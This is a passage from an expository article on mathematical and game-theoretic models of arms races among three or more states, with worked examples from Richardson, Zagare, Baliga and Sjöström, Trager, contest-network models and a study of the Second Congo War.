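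A simpler model shows how this can happen. Let y be a state's present arms as a share of the most it could hold. With two states, the rival sets its own level for next year at r times y(1 − y), so its reaction grows until y reaches half the maximum and then declines. The pair settles at a lasting level if r is between 1 and 3. With three states, if each reacts in full to both rivals, the reactions add up and the upper limit on r falls to 1.5. At r = 1.9, two states settle at 0.47, but three behave chaotically, and a small difference in their starting levels soon grows. If all three start at 0.300, they hold 0.18 after eight years and 0.57 after nine, compared with 0.26 and 0.72 if they start at 0.303.

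Adding a third rival halves the limit, as in Richardson's linear equations. Both results assume that a state reacts to a new rival as strongly as to its old one. If each state instead split a fixed amount of attention between its two rivals, the limit would stay at 3.

Saperstein also uses "instability" differently from Richardson. He means that a race is unpredictable, though it can stay within bounds forever, whereas an unstable race in Richardson's model grows without limit but is easy to forecast. As in his alliance model, Saperstein uses chaos to represent war, and *Complex dynamics and control of arms race* does the same.

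The equations don't support the step from chaos to war, because they contain arms levels but no decision to fight. Saperstein (1994), in *Chaos As A Tool For Exploring Questions of International Security*, calls it a postulate that a larger stable range means a less war-prone world, and describes his models as "not empirically founded". The European budgets of 1909 to 1913 fit the postulate poorly, because they followed a nearly straight line and a world war still followed. Chaos does imply that forecasts fail after a few steps, however good the model. Hill (1992), in *Deterministic Quasi-Periodic Behavior of An Arms Race Model*, likewise found that moderately simple two-nation models can behave in ways that look unpredictable. Such unpredictability could make miscalculation, and through it war, more likely, but that claim needs its own evidence.

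### Which delays do harm

In Richardson's linear model with no negative links, a race that is stable when every state knows its rivals' arms immediately stays stable however late that information arrives. This is a standard theorem about what control theorists call positive systems.

The matrix test for many nations explains why. With delays, its weighted total of surplus arms must also include the arming that those surpluses will provoke once the other states learn of them. A delay postpones these reactions but does not change their size, so fatigue still outweighs them and the surpluses die away. Deficits die away in the same way, and so does any mixture of surpluses and deficits, because it is a sum of the two cases.

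Delays in learning of a rival's arms slow both the decline of a surplus and runaway growth. In a pair with fatigue coefficients of 1 and links of 0.6, a shared surplus normally halves in 1.7 years, but it takes 4.2 years if each state learns of the other's arms two years late. Delay cannot stabilise an unstable system. With a one-year delay, arms in the runaway triplet with links of 0.6 still grow, but by about 10 per cent a year instead of 22.

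Delay in a state's own restraint, by contrast, can make its forces oscillate. Suppose a government with no rivals cuts its forces according to the burden they imposed τ years ago, so that dx/dt = −αx(t − τ), where α is the fatigue coefficient. It keeps cutting after the surplus has gone, ends up with too few forces, and then rebuilds for too long. These swings die away only if ατ is less than π/2. If α is 1 per year, the delay must be shorter than about 1.57 years.

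The table gives the limits for the pair with links of 0.6.

| What is late | Stable if the delay is below |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the rival's arms | No limit |
| The state's own restraint | 1.16 years |
| Both | 0.98 years |

Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, analyse the case in which both countries react after the same delay. They prove that a pair that is stable without delay stays stable only if the delay is below a critical value. Above that value, arms levels oscillate, and increasing the delay further never restores stability. They also correct the first published estimate of the critical delay, which was three times too long.

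Their formula amounts to dividing π/2 by the fastest rate at which any disturbance would die away without delay. In their example, one state has a fatigue coefficient of 2 and a defence coefficient of 3, and the other has 1 and ¼. If the rates are yearly, the limit is π/5, or 0.63 years. Mutual fear shortens the limit, but late restraint creates it, so setting both defence coefficients to zero, which stops each state reacting to the other, raises it only to 0.79 years.

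In a pair of identical rivals, an imbalance dies out faster than any other disturbance, so as delay lengthens, the first swings to appear are those in which one state's arms are high while the other's are low. In larger groups too, the disturbance that dies out fastest is the first to start swinging. With fatigue coefficients of 1 and two-way links of 0.4, a triangle tolerates 1.12 years of delay, the same as a pair, and a chain of three tolerates 1.00. The triangle tolerates slightly more delay than the chain even though it is much easier to push into a runaway race.

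Beyond the limit, the outcome depends on how hostility responds to very large arsenals. Faria and Martynyuk show that if the response weakens, the result can be a lasting cycle of arming and relaxation, while if it accelerates, the calm state may end abruptly. They conclude that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible "even if both sides desire it." That conclusion is too strong, because the model produces oscillating arms levels, and does so only when restraint is delayed, which slow intelligence alone does not cause. They also suggest that a race risks getting out of control once the strength of reaction multiplied by the delay exceeds 1/e, about 0.37. That threshold comes from a condition needed for one of their proofs, and the true limit for identical rivals with constant coefficients is more than four times higher.

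In practice, the harmful kind of delay probably comes from procurement. If ships arrive years after a government orders them, and it bases its orders on the ships afloat today, both its reaction and its restraint come late. Counting ships on order as if already delivered would remove much of the problem.

### Misjudged strength

*A mathematical model of arm races* (2025), in the Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation, distinguishes each competitor's true military strength from its "estimated military strength" and tracks how the two change together. The distinction matters because a state can react only to the estimate.

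Out-of-date estimates act like delays, so with positive links they change neither stability nor the final arms levels. A persistent bias can change both. If every state overestimates its rivals by a quarter, a true reaction ratio of 0.8 works like a ratio of 1. These errors multiply along a one-way chain, so in a chain of four, state 4 adds a full unit for each unit state 1 adds, instead of 0.51. In a triangle with ratios of 0.42, a 20 per cent overestimate raises the effective ratio to 0.504, just over the limit of 0.5, and starts a runaway race.

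A fixed error has a different effect. Suppose state 2 always overestimates state 1's arms by 10 units, in a one-way chain where each state adds 0.8 units for every unit it perceives in the state before it. State 2 then adds 8 units, state 3 adds 6.4 and state 4 adds 5.1. The effect shrinks along the chain, but state 3 arms even if its intelligence about state 2 is perfect, because state 2's extra weapons are real.

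If the two states react to each other, state 2's overestimate can later appear correct. When both reaction ratios are 0.8, the 10 imaginary units eventually lead state 2 to hold about 22 more units and state 1 about 18 more. State 1's real increase is then almost twice the imagined one, so a later inquiry that compared the original warning with state 1's actual arsenal might conclude that the warning had understated the threat.

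Errors that are as often too low as too high cancel out on average in the linear model, but not when reactions have a threshold. The states in the earlier example ignore the first 10 units and answer each further unit with 1.5. If state 1 adds 8 units, a well-informed state 2 does nothing. If state 2's estimate is equally likely to be 3 or 13, it does nothing half the time and adds 4.5 units the other half, an average of 2.25. State 3 ignores an increase of 4.5, so the false alarm goes no further. An estimate of 40 would make state 2 add 45 units, and each later state would add more than the one before.

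## Games of fear among three or more states

In Richardson's model, states react automatically to their rivals' arms. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that these states never decide whether to arm or to attack.

Game theory adds the missing account of how states choose. A state's best reply is the action that serves it best, given what it expects its rivals to do. In an equilibrium, every state's action is a best reply to the others', so none can gain by changing its action alone. A state may also have private information, such as how costly it finds arming, that its rivals can only guess. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) uses "mistrust" for uncertainty about what kind of opponent a state faces, such as what a rival's missiles are for, and "misperception" for uncertainty about what the opponent has done, such as how many missiles it has built.

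In Fearon's own model, two states repeatedly decide whether to add a unit of arms and whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times the defender's arms. If the states are identical and value conquest enough, they build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other adds none. Each stops at 1 unit if m is 3, at 2 units if m is 2, and at 3 units if m is 1.5. The buildup does not itself cause war, but states that expect it to be long and expensive may prefer to fight at once.

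This result may not hold with a third state. Suppose any two of three equally armed states might join forces against the other. If m is 2 or less, two states together can always defeat the third, so no level of arms is safe. If m is 3, each state needs 3 units to be safe from two rivals that each add a unit unnoticed, instead of the 1 unit it needs against a single rival. This example only applies arithmetic to Fearon's rule and ignores how the attackers would divide their gains.

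### When some of the rivals gain by pausing

In *Multilateral Arms Races*, Zagare (2021) treats arming by three states as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each state either arms or pauses. Each does better by arming, whatever the others do, but if all three arm, they end up worse off than if all had paused. The table gives one state's payoff.

| | If it pauses | If it arms |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rival pauses | −1/3 | 0 |
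| One rival pauses | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Both rivals pause | 1 | 4/3 |

Arming always pays 1/3 more, so all three arm and get 0, although each would get 1 if all paused.

These payoffs assume that a state that pauses loses 1 unit itself and creates 2 units of benefit, such as lower tension, which all three states share equally. The pausing state therefore gets back only 2/3 of a unit. If two states shared the benefit, each would get a full unit, and the pausing state would break even.

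Zagare emphasises another reason why a third state makes restraint harder. The dilemma among three states contains another dilemma within each pair. Suppose A announces that it will arm. B and C then get 1/3 each if both pause and nothing if both arm, so as a pair they should pause. But if one of them breaks an agreement to pause, it gets 2/3 and the other gets −1/3.

He cites experiments in which people cooperated less in groups of three than in pairs, and less still in larger groups. In another experiment he cites, larger groups cooperated more if the gain from cooperation grew faster than the group, so group size alone does not determine how much people cooperate.

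For n states, let r be the benefit that one pausing state creates, divided by its cost. If m states pause while the rest arm, each of the m gets mr/n − 1, so they gain only if

m > n/r

With r = 2, two states out of three gain by pausing together, as do three out of four or six out of ten. Among three states, no pair gains if r is 1.5 or less, while if r is above 3, each state gains by pausing even alone, so the dilemma disappears.

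Zagare considers such a group the most important condition for a rational pause, because it can compensate the others for joining. In the example, if B and C pause and A arms, B and C get 1/3 each and A gets 4/3, a total of 2. If A pauses too, the total is 3, so B and C can let A have 5/3 and still keep 2/3 each.

Zagare compares this bargaining to the Washington Naval Conference of 1921. The United States and Britain agreed on a plan to fix their battleship tonnage and Japan's in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan wanted 10:10:7, but accepted the plan after the other two let it keep a newer battleship and promised not to fortify some of their Pacific bases. At Geneva in 1927, the United States and Britain could not agree on what counted as parity in smaller ships, and the talks failed. Zagare also uses the case to answer Samuel Huntington, who held that every apparent race among three or more states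 was really a collection of races between two.

Payments do not remove the temptation to cheat, however. In the example, B and C each give up 1/3 to bring A in. If B then arms secretly while the others pause, it gets 4/3 minus its payment, or 1, instead of 2/3, so the agreement still needs inspections or penalties. In most Prisoner's Dilemma models of arms control, a cheated state can punish the cheater later by arming again. Fearon's more serious objection is that if the cheater uses its lead to attack, the victim may not survive to punish it.

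### Two challengers and one defender

A state with two rivals may also worry that a crisis with one will tempt the other. *Double deterrence* (Zagare, 2023), written for a project supporting US Strategic Command, analyses this case. The first challenger decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the defender complies or resists, and if the defender resists, the first challenger backs down or presses on. The second challenger can make its own demand only after the first has won its demand or started a conflict.

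Zagare distinguishes four types of defender and three types of each of the two challengers, which gives 36 combinations. If every player knows the others' types, his rules imply that the status quo survives in 26 of them. The second challenger's type makes a significant difference in only four. In those four, the defender would rather give way than fight, the first challenger will press on only if it expects help, and the second is willing to join in. Zagare concludes that a defender should concentrate on its primary opponent.

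The four combinations could be common in practice, because the counts are not probabilities. The counts also depend on the order of moves, because the second challenger can never start the crisis. When players are unsure of one another's types, Zagare expects the second challenger to matter most if the defender's threat to resist is moderately credible.

NSI (2021), a research firm, concluded that deterrence theory does not change with three powers of equal rank. That may be right about how each state reasons, but in Zagare's four cases the same reasoning leads to a different outcome because a third state is present.

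### How fear of a few can make everyone arm

The games described so far take each state's wish to arm as given. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) explains how two governments that both prefer not to arm can end up arming because neither is sure the other shares that preference.

Each government decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to acquire new weapons. If neither arms, both get 0. A government that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses d. A government that arms incurs a cost c, which only it knows, and gains μ if its rival stays unarmed. The cost can be political or moral as well as financial.

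If a government thinks its rival will arm with probability p, arming gives it (1 − p)μ − c on average, and staying unarmed gives it −pd. It therefore arms if

c < μ + (d − μ)p

A government whose cost of arming is below μ arms whatever it expects its rival to do. Baliga and Sjöström assume that such governments are rare. They also assume that every possible cost is below d, so any government would arm if it were sure its rival would.

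Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with μ = 0.05 and d = 1.2. Five per cent of possible governments then arm whatever their rival does. A government that knows this expects its rival to arm with a probability of at least 0.05, so it arms too if its cost is below 0.05 + 1.15 × 0.05, or about 0.11. The probability is now at least 0.11, which raises the cut-off to 0.17, then to 0.25 and 0.34. At the tenth step the cut-off passes 1 and every government arms, although 95 per cent of them would have preferred that neither side arm. These steps all take place in the governments' reasoning, before either has bought any weapons.

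The spiral continues until every government arms if, for every cost c, the share of possible governments with costs below c is at least c/d. Governments with low costs must be common enough at each step to frighten those with slightly higher costs. If low costs are rare, the spiral stops. Suppose that, with the same μ and d, the share of governments with costs below c is c² instead of c. Universal arming is then no longer the only equilibrium. There is another in which only about 3 governments in 1,000 arm.

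Within a pair, the spiral also requires each government to be unsure of the other's cost. In the first example, if everyone knows one government's cost and it is above 0.11, that government can safely stay unarmed. Its rival then arms only if it is among the 5 per cent that always arm.

Talk can also stop it, even though governments can break a promise not to arm without penalty, and all have a reason to sound peaceful because they want their rivals to stay unarmed. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, governments with intermediate costs of arming announce that they are hawks, while those with the lowest and highest costs call themselves doves. Two hawks trust each other and stay unarmed, because governments set on arming always call themselves doves. When a hawk meets a dove, both arm. When two doves meet, those with high costs stay unarmed, and those with very low costs arm and take advantage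 of them.

Governments with intermediate costs of arming are willing to be identified as hawks because they care most about matching what their rival does, and a hawk always knows what will happen next. Their announcement also protects the other governments. The spiral spreads from governments with one cost to those with slightly higher costs, so it stops at the gap left when the intermediate governments identify themselves.

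In the example with evenly spread costs, the chance that neither side arms rises from zero to about 43 per cent with this kind of talk. If only one government in 1,000 would arm regardless, the chance is about 85 per cent. Governments still determined to arm go undetected, so peaceful ones are sometimes caught unarmed.

Talk may fail to resolve doubts about weapons, even though it works for doubts about motives. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013), two states receive slightly inaccurate information about whether military technology favours attack. Both can be certain that it favours defence, and that neither wants to strike first, yet still refuse to cooperate. Each fears that the other is less certain, or that the other doubts that its rival is certain, and so on. Acharya and Ramsay prove that without talk neither state ever cooperates, and that in many cases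 talk makes no difference.

### A third party that provokes two rivals

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, a later paper by Baliga and Sjöström, adds to the model a third party that can only speak. It also allows some governments to have costs so high that they never arm, and the gain μ to exceed the loss d.

How a government responds to the fear that its rival will arm depends on whether d or μ is larger. If d is larger, the government mainly fears being the only one unarmed, so it is more inclined to arm when its rival is likely to, and the two sides' arming decisions are strategic complements. If μ is larger, it mainly hopes to be the only one armed, so it backs down when its rival is likely to arm, and the decisions are strategic substitutes. Baliga and Sjöström associate complements with the spiral of fear before the First World War, and substitutes with the lack of deterrence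 that emboldened Hitler before the Second.

The third party, unlike government B, knows government A's cost. It makes a public statement before A and B choose whether to arm. It may be a provocateur, which wants A to arm and B to stay unarmed, or a pacifist, which wants neither to arm.

With complements, only the provocateur has any influence. It sends a message when A would stay unarmed if left alone but would arm out of fear. B understands this, expects A to arm and usually arms too, which justifies A's fear. A pacifist would always send whatever message calmed B, so B would learn nothing from it.

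Suppose that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with μ = 0.1 and d = 0.7. Without a third party, each government arms with probability 0.25. With a provocateur, A arms with probability 0.52 and B with probability 0.41. Even when B hears no provocation, it arms with probability 0.33, more than it would without a provocateur, because it can infer that A is not one of the hesitant governments a provocateur would have tried to frighten. Both A and B would be better off without the provocateur, whatever their costs.

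When arming decisions are strategic substitutes, only the pacifist has any influence, and its effect is mixed. The pacifist speaks when A would otherwise arm but will back down if A expects B to arm. If μ is 0.7 and d is 0.2, A's probability of arming falls from 0.47 to 0.35, but B's rises from 0.47 to 0.53.

Baliga and Sjöström apply the model to the attack on India's parliament in December 2001, which they attribute to militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilised, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. These events fit the complements case, but a single episode cannot establish what the militants' sponsors intended. A foreign state could act as the provocateur only if it knew one government's intentions better than the rival did, and an ally or a domestic faction is probably more likely to have that knowledge.

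### Fear passing along a chain

Published games in which fear passes along a chain of states seem to be very rare. In 2023 Zagare knew of no earlier game with two challengers linked like his. *Modelling Multi-actor Security Dilemma* (Drmola 2016) begins with a dynamic model of the two-sided Cold War race. But Baliga and Sjöström's rule for arming is simple enough to extend, and the following figures illustrate such an extension.

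Suppose each state watches only the one before it. Costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, with μ = 0.1 and d = 0.7, so a state arms with probability 0.1 + 0.6p if the state before it arms with probability p. If state 1 is certain to arm, state 2 arms with probability 0.70, state 3 with probability 0.52 and state 4 with probability 0.41, and the probability falls toward 0.25 further along the chain. If state 1 is certain not to arm, the probabilities for states 2, 3 and 4 are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.20, and they rise toward 0.25 further along. State 1's decision changes state 2's probability of arming by 60 percentage points, state 4's by 22 and the tenth state's by only 1.

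These averages are the same whether each state sees what the previous one did or has to guess. State 3 arms with probability 0.7 if it sees state 2 arm and with probability 0.1 if it sees state 2 refrain. Since state 2 arms 70 per cent of the time, state 3's average probability of arming is again 0.52.

The damping comes from the wide spread of costs. If the probability that a rival arms rises by 0.1, the cut-off rises by 0.06, and only 6 per cent of possible governments have costs between the old and new cut-offs. If all costs lay between 0.3 and 0.6 instead, the same change would affect 20 per cent of them, and fear could grow along the chain. A probability of 0.7 at one state would lead to 0.73, 0.80, 0.93 and 1 at the next four, while a probability of 0.6 would lead to 0.53, 0.40, 0.13 and 0. The slope of the rule, 0.6 in the first case and 2 in the second, plays the same role as Richardson's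 reaction ratio, but it depends on how alike governments are as well as how frightened they are.

When arming decisions are strategic substitutes, the effect alternates from one state to the next. With μ = 0.7 and d = 0.2, each state after the first arms with probability 0.7 − 0.5p, where p is the probability that the preceding state arms. If state 1 is certain to arm, the next three arm with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and later states approach 0.47. State 2 is unlikely to arm, which encourages state 3 to arm, which discourages state 4. An observer who compared only states 1 and 3 might think that they were reacting to each other.

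Even within one pair of real rivals, the two sides may respond to each other differently. Baliga and Sjöström cite studies of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict which found that Palestinian violence increased Israeli violence, while Israeli violence either had no effect on Palestinian violence or deterred it. In a one-way chain, where each state responds only to the one before it, the effect of a buildup by the first state depends on the number of substitute links, in which more arming by one state makes the next less likely to arm. The buildup makes the last state more likely to arm if that number is even and less likely if it is odd.

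Feedback is added when neighbours fear each other. In the case of complements, suppose a state loses d if it is unarmed while any neighbour is armed, and gains μ only if it arms and no neighbour does. The table gives the probabilities of arming in a chain of four states.

| Links | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| One-way, state 1 certain to arm | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
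| Two-way | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Two-way, state 1 certain to arm | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Two-way fear makes every state more likely to arm, but it also reduces the effect of state 1's decision on the others, because they are already frightened. Learning that state 1 will certainly arm nearly doubles state 4's probability of arming in the one-way chain, but adds less than 4 percentage points in the two-way chain.

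Under the same rule, each of two mutual rivals arms with probability 0.25, each of three with probability 0.61 and each of four with probability 0.68. Adding a third rival therefore raises the probability far more than adding a fourth. This triangle has a resting point, unlike Richardson's triangle with links of 0.6, because a probability cannot exceed one and because one armed rival is as alarming as two in this model. If a second armed rival made being unarmed worse, more governments would arm.

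### Support that is credible because it is risky

A third state may want to tell a rival that it will defend a friend. The rival has reason to doubt this, because a state can easily say so without meaning it. Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, observes that most formal models of such signals involve only two states, and identifies a way to make a signal credible that requires three states.

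In his game, a third party first says whether it would fight for a weaker state, the protégé. The protégé then makes a demand on a target. If the target refuses, the protégé decides whether to fight, and if it does, the third party decides whether to join. Declared support emboldens the protégé to demand more, which makes war more likely. A third party that does not intend to fight may therefore prefer to stay silent, because the protégé might otherwise fight alone and lose.

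Suppose that the protégé holds 0.7 of whatever is in dispute, and would win a war with probability 0.75 if the third party helped and 0.2 if it did not. There is an even chance that the target would fight rather than give in. The third party values the outcome as the protégé does, but fighting would lower its payoff by 0.2 if it is willing to fight and by 0.9 if it is not. If the third party declares support, the protégé demands everything. A third party that is bluffing gets 1 if the target gives in and 0.2 on average if the target fights. Its expected payoff is 0.6, less than the 0.7 it would get by saying nothing. A third party that means to fight gets 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55 in a war and 0.775 overall, which is more than 0.7, so it declares support. The target can therefore believe the declaration. All these values come from Trager's example, except the protégé's 0.2 chance of winning alone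 and the even chance that the target fights.

With these values, the statement is credible only if the probability that the target would fight is between 0.375 and about 0.67. Below that range, a third party that does not intend to fight gains by bluffing, and above it, even one that does intend to fight prefers to keep quiet. The third party must also not be so strong that the target would certainly give in, because a promise of support would then carry no risk and any third party would make it. Trager concludes that a stronger third party can make war more likely by making honest signals impossible.

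The third party and its protégé must also want much the same thing. Trager contrasts Czechoslovakia in 1938 with Belgium. Britain and France would not have wanted the Czechs to fight Germany alone, so Germany could have learned something from a promise of help. Britain might have wanted Belgium to resist an invasion even without immediate British help, because an enemy could attack Britain from Belgian soil. The enemy would therefore have learned little from a British promise to Belgium through this mechanism. Trager also applies the argument to Taiwan. If the United States openly backed independence, Taiwan would be more likely to move towards it and China more likely to attack, so China would be right to take the American commitment more seriously.

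In Trager's model, states bargain but cannot add to their forces. If they could, the target might respond to a credible promise of support by building more weapons.

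## Rivals who divide one budget among several conflicts

In most of the models so far, each state has a single level of arms, and all its rivals react to it. But a state with several rivals may have to decide how much to spend against each one, since troops guarding one border can't guard another. Economists study this decision as a set of contests on a network. In each contest, a formula called the contest success function turns the rivals' efforts into their chances of winning. The numerical examples below are illustrations unless a source is named.

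### A separate contest for each pair of rivals

In the model of Franke and Öztürk (2015), in *Conflict networks*, a link between two states means that they are in conflict. State i spends eᵢⱼ against rival j, which spends eⱼᵢ in return, and i wins with probability

eᵢⱼ/(eᵢⱼ + eⱼᵢ)

A state that spends twice as much as its rival on a conflict has a two-in-three chance of winning it. The loser of each conflict pays the winner a fixed sum. All states choose their spending at the same time, and each state's cost rises faster than its total spending, for example as the square of that total.

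The conflicts are linked because each further unit costs more than the last, so spending against one rival makes spending against another more expensive. If every unit cost the same, a state could treat each conflict separately. A strict budget limit is the extreme case of rising cost. The cost depends only on the state's own spending, whereas in a competition for scarce chips a rival's purchases would raise it too.

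Franke and Öztürk prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. In it, every state spends something in each of its conflicts, because a very small effort would beat a rival that spent nothing.

To put numbers on it, suppose that the winner of each conflict gets 1, the loser gets nothing, and a state's cost is half the square of its total spending Eᵢ. In each of its conflicts, the state then spends up to the point where

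eⱼᵢ/(eᵢⱼ + eⱼᵢ)² = Eᵢ

The left side is how much a little more spending raises a rival's chance of winning, and the right side is what that spending costs. Two rivals with no other enemies each spend 0.5.

When three states form a line, with B in conflict with both A and C, A and C each spend about 0.49 and B spends about 0.35 on each conflict. Total effort is about 1.68. B spends more than either neighbour, about 0.70 in all, but has only a 41 per cent chance of winning each conflict.

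If B makes peace with C, total effort falls to 1.0, but effort in the remaining conflict rises from 0.84 to 1.0, because B can now concentrate on A, and A spends slightly more against an equal opponent.

When each rival requires separate weapons and one budget pays for them all, a new threat lowers effort in the existing conflict. In the same example, adding C reduces B's effort against A from 0.50 to 0.35, and A's effort against B falls from 0.50 to 0.49. In Richardson's model, by contrast, C's arms would lead B to arm more, and A would arm more in reply.

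The effect also fades quickly along the line. If a fourth state, D, enters a conflict with C, C's effort against B falls by 0.136. B's effort against C rises by 0.008, its effort against A falls by 0.003, and A's effort falls by only 0.0003.

### More conflicts, less effort in each

The table gives the equilibrium for several patterns of conflict.

| Pattern | Conflicts | Effort per conflict, both sides together | Total effort |
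|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Line of three | 2 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| Triangle | 3 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| One state against four others | 4 | 0.71 | 2.83 |
| Four mutual rivals | 6 | 0.58 | 3.46 |

Total effort rises with the number of conflicts, but it does not grow without limit as in Richardson's triangle, because the prizes are fixed and this limits what any state will spend to win them. If each of n states has d rivals, total effort is n√d/2. *Conflict and Networks* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier, 2015) likewise reports the general result that total effort in such networks rises with both the number of states and the number of rivals each has. When the prize is a transfer from loser to winner, every state in these networks expects to lose overall, because gains and losses from the conflicts cancel out on average and the effort is wasted.

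No state can escape the conflict by disarming alone, since its rivals would then win with little effort. *A Noncooperative Model of Contest Network Formation* (Huremović, 2019) lets players choose whom to fight as well as how hard. If players ignore that a new opponent will fight back, everyone generally ends up fighting everyone, although each pair would be better off at peace.

If players do expect a new opponent to fight back, and pairs can agree to stop fighting, any conflict that lasts divides the players into classes. Members of a class leave one another alone and fight everyone outside it. The largest class consists of attackers, who have the advantage in all their conflicts, and the smallest consists of victims, who have it in none. Players who start out identical end up unequal because a player with many enemies, such as B in the line of three, can spend little against each and so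 becomes an attractive target for others.

### When peace raises total effort

Ending a conflict lowers total effort in every pattern in the table. Franke and Öztürk identify a class of networks in which this is always true, but show that ending a conflict can raise total effort outside this class.

Suppose that two large states are in conflict with each other, and each is also in conflict with a separate group of 20 minor states that have no other enemies. Total effort across all the states is 18.8, and it rises to 18.9 if the two large states make peace. Each large state's effort falls from 1.78 to 1.73, but it now directs more effort against each of its minor opponents. The 40 minor states respond by raising their effort from 0.381 to 0.386 each, and these increases add up to more than the large states' reductions.

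The increase here is only about half a per cent, and it requires at least ten minor rivals on each side. With fewer, peace lowers the total. The example depends on many small conflicts, each sensitive to what the large states do. This result is a reason to check what a peace agreement frees its parties to do elsewhere, but it is hardly an argument against peace agreements in general.

The minor states spend more because they are ahead in their conflicts. In this kind of contest, a state with better than even odds increases its effort when its rival does, while a state with worse than even odds reduces it. As Huremović points out, arming decisions are therefore neither always strategic complements nor always strategic substitutes. They can switch from one to the other between the same two states as the states' relative strength changes.

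### Strengthening or weakening one party

Outside powers often arm one side in a many-sided war or embargo another. In *How strength asymmetries shape multi-sided conflicts*, Cortes-Corrales and Gorny (2024) extend Franke and Öztürk's model to study how such interventions affect conflicts among the other parties.

In one example, four equal parties all fight one another. Each conflict is worth 1,000 to the winner, and costs rise so steeply with effort that each party's budget is almost fixed. Each party puts an effort of 0.416 into each of its three conflicts, so the four parties' efforts total 4.99. If party 1's effort becomes five times as effective, its rivals cut their effort against it by roughly 70 per cent and raise their effort against one another by about a third. Total effort falls slightly, to 4.89. Party 1's expected payoff rises from 1,500 to 2,826, while each rival's falls to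 1,058.

If party 1 becomes weaker, the others again spend less against it and more against one another, because they no longer need to spend as much to beat it. Both sides put the most effort into a conflict when they are equally strong, so a move away from equality in either direction frees effort for other conflicts. The chances of winning in conflicts between the unchanged parties stay at one half, because both sides fight harder.

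Cortes-Corrales and Gorny prove these results only for small changes from equal strength, in networks where every party has the same number of rivals. In their four-party example, however, the results hold for changes ranging from a tenfold fall in effectiveness to a twelvefold rise. The results also imply that helping a weak party catch up with its rivals raises total effort.

A party can also be hurt when a friend becomes stronger. In another example, parties 1 and 2 each fight parties 3 and 4 but not each other. When party 1 becomes five times as effective, party 2's expected payoff falls from 983 to 803, because parties 3 and 4 shift much of their effort from fighting party 1 to fighting party 2.

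By contrast, if party 1 in the four-party case comes to value victory over party 4 ten times as highly, it more than doubles its effort in that conflict and puts less into its conflicts with parties 2 and 3. Total effort rises by 0.6 per cent, and party 1 accounts for all of the increase. The expected payoffs of parties 2 and 3 rise by 17 per cent.

### Weapons that serve against every rival

These results assume that effort against one rival is useless against another. This is true of fortifications on one border, but a long-range missile may threaten several rivals at once. India's missiles, for example, apparently serve against both China and Pakistan.

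Suppose that everything B buys counts in full against both A and C. The table compares this with the earlier case of separate weapons.

| | B's total spending | B's strength against A | A's spending | B's chance of beating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is B's only rival | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| C appears, separate weapons | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 41% |
| C appears, weapons usable against both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 59% |

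If each state can use the same weapons against both rivals, C's appearance makes B more dangerous to A, as in Richardson's model. But all three states spend exactly as much as they would if they needed separate weapons for each rival, so their budgets alone don't show whether A has become safer or less safe.

A's spending falls slightly in both cases because A and B began as equals, and any move away from equality discourages effort. The two cases differ more if A starts ahead, for example by valuing victory over B at 4 instead of 1. A then spends 0.94 and B spends 0.47 before C appears. When C appears, A's spending rises to 0.99 if B can use the same weapons against both rivals, but falls to 0.86 if B needs separate weapons for each.

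Richardson's positive sign therefore returns for the whole chain only when B's weapons can be used against A and A responds to a stronger B by arming more. In this contest, A responds this way only while it is ahead. A state that has fallen far behind reduces its effort, whereas in Richardson's equations its reaction would keep growing.

Many weapons lie between the two extremes, because a state can move them from one front to another at some cost. *Interconnected Contests* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Zhou, 2025) analyses two players who fight on several battlefields, where part of the effort on one also counts on others. If the players can choose these connections freely, each makes all its effort count on every battlefield, and they spend as much as they would in a single contest for all the prizes combined. The model has only two players, so it does not cover how a third would react, but it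 suggests that states will prefer flexible weapons when flexibility is cheap.

A missile can deter two countries at once, but its owner can fire it at only one of them. The same arsenal may therefore count in full against each rival in peacetime, as in Richardson's model, but have to be divided between them if both attack together.

### Allies and enemies in the Second Congo War

The Second Congo War began in 1998 and drew in armies from neighbouring countries and many rebel groups and militias. In *Networks in Conflict* (2017), König, Rohner and colleagues used the war to measure how one group's fighting affects others. In their model, each group chooses a single level of effort, which counts against all its enemies.

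The groups compete for shares of one prize, such as territory and natural resources. A group's share depends on its "operational performance", which is

φᵢ = xᵢ + β × (allies' total effort) − γ × (enemies' total effort)

where xᵢ is the group's own effort, and β and γ lie between 0 and 1. The group receives φᵢ divided by the sum of all groups' φ, and pays the cost of its own effort. Groups may also differ in size, wealth or leadership, which adds a fixed amount to each one's performance.

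In equilibrium, each group's performance depends only on the pattern of alliances and enmities. If an enemy adds one unit of effort, the group's performance drops by γ, and the group adds γ units of its own effort to restore it. If an ally adds one unit, the group can cut its own effort by β. Richardson's model at rest follows the same rules, with a reaction ratio of γ towards each enemy and −β towards each ally. Each group's effort is proportional to its centrality in the network, so groups with many enemies tend to fight harder and groups with many allies tend to fight less.

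König and colleagues' formula implies that allies lower a group's share of the prize and enemies raise it, although they state the opposite. A group with allies has a reason to hold back, because its effort also improves its allies' performance and hence their claims on the prize. It therefore ends up with a smaller share.

The data cover 80 armed groups from 1998 to 2010. A group's effort is the number of violent events it took part in each year. The researchers identified allies and enemies from expert accounts, supplemented by records of who had fought beside or against whom. On average, a group had about three enemies and between two and three allies.

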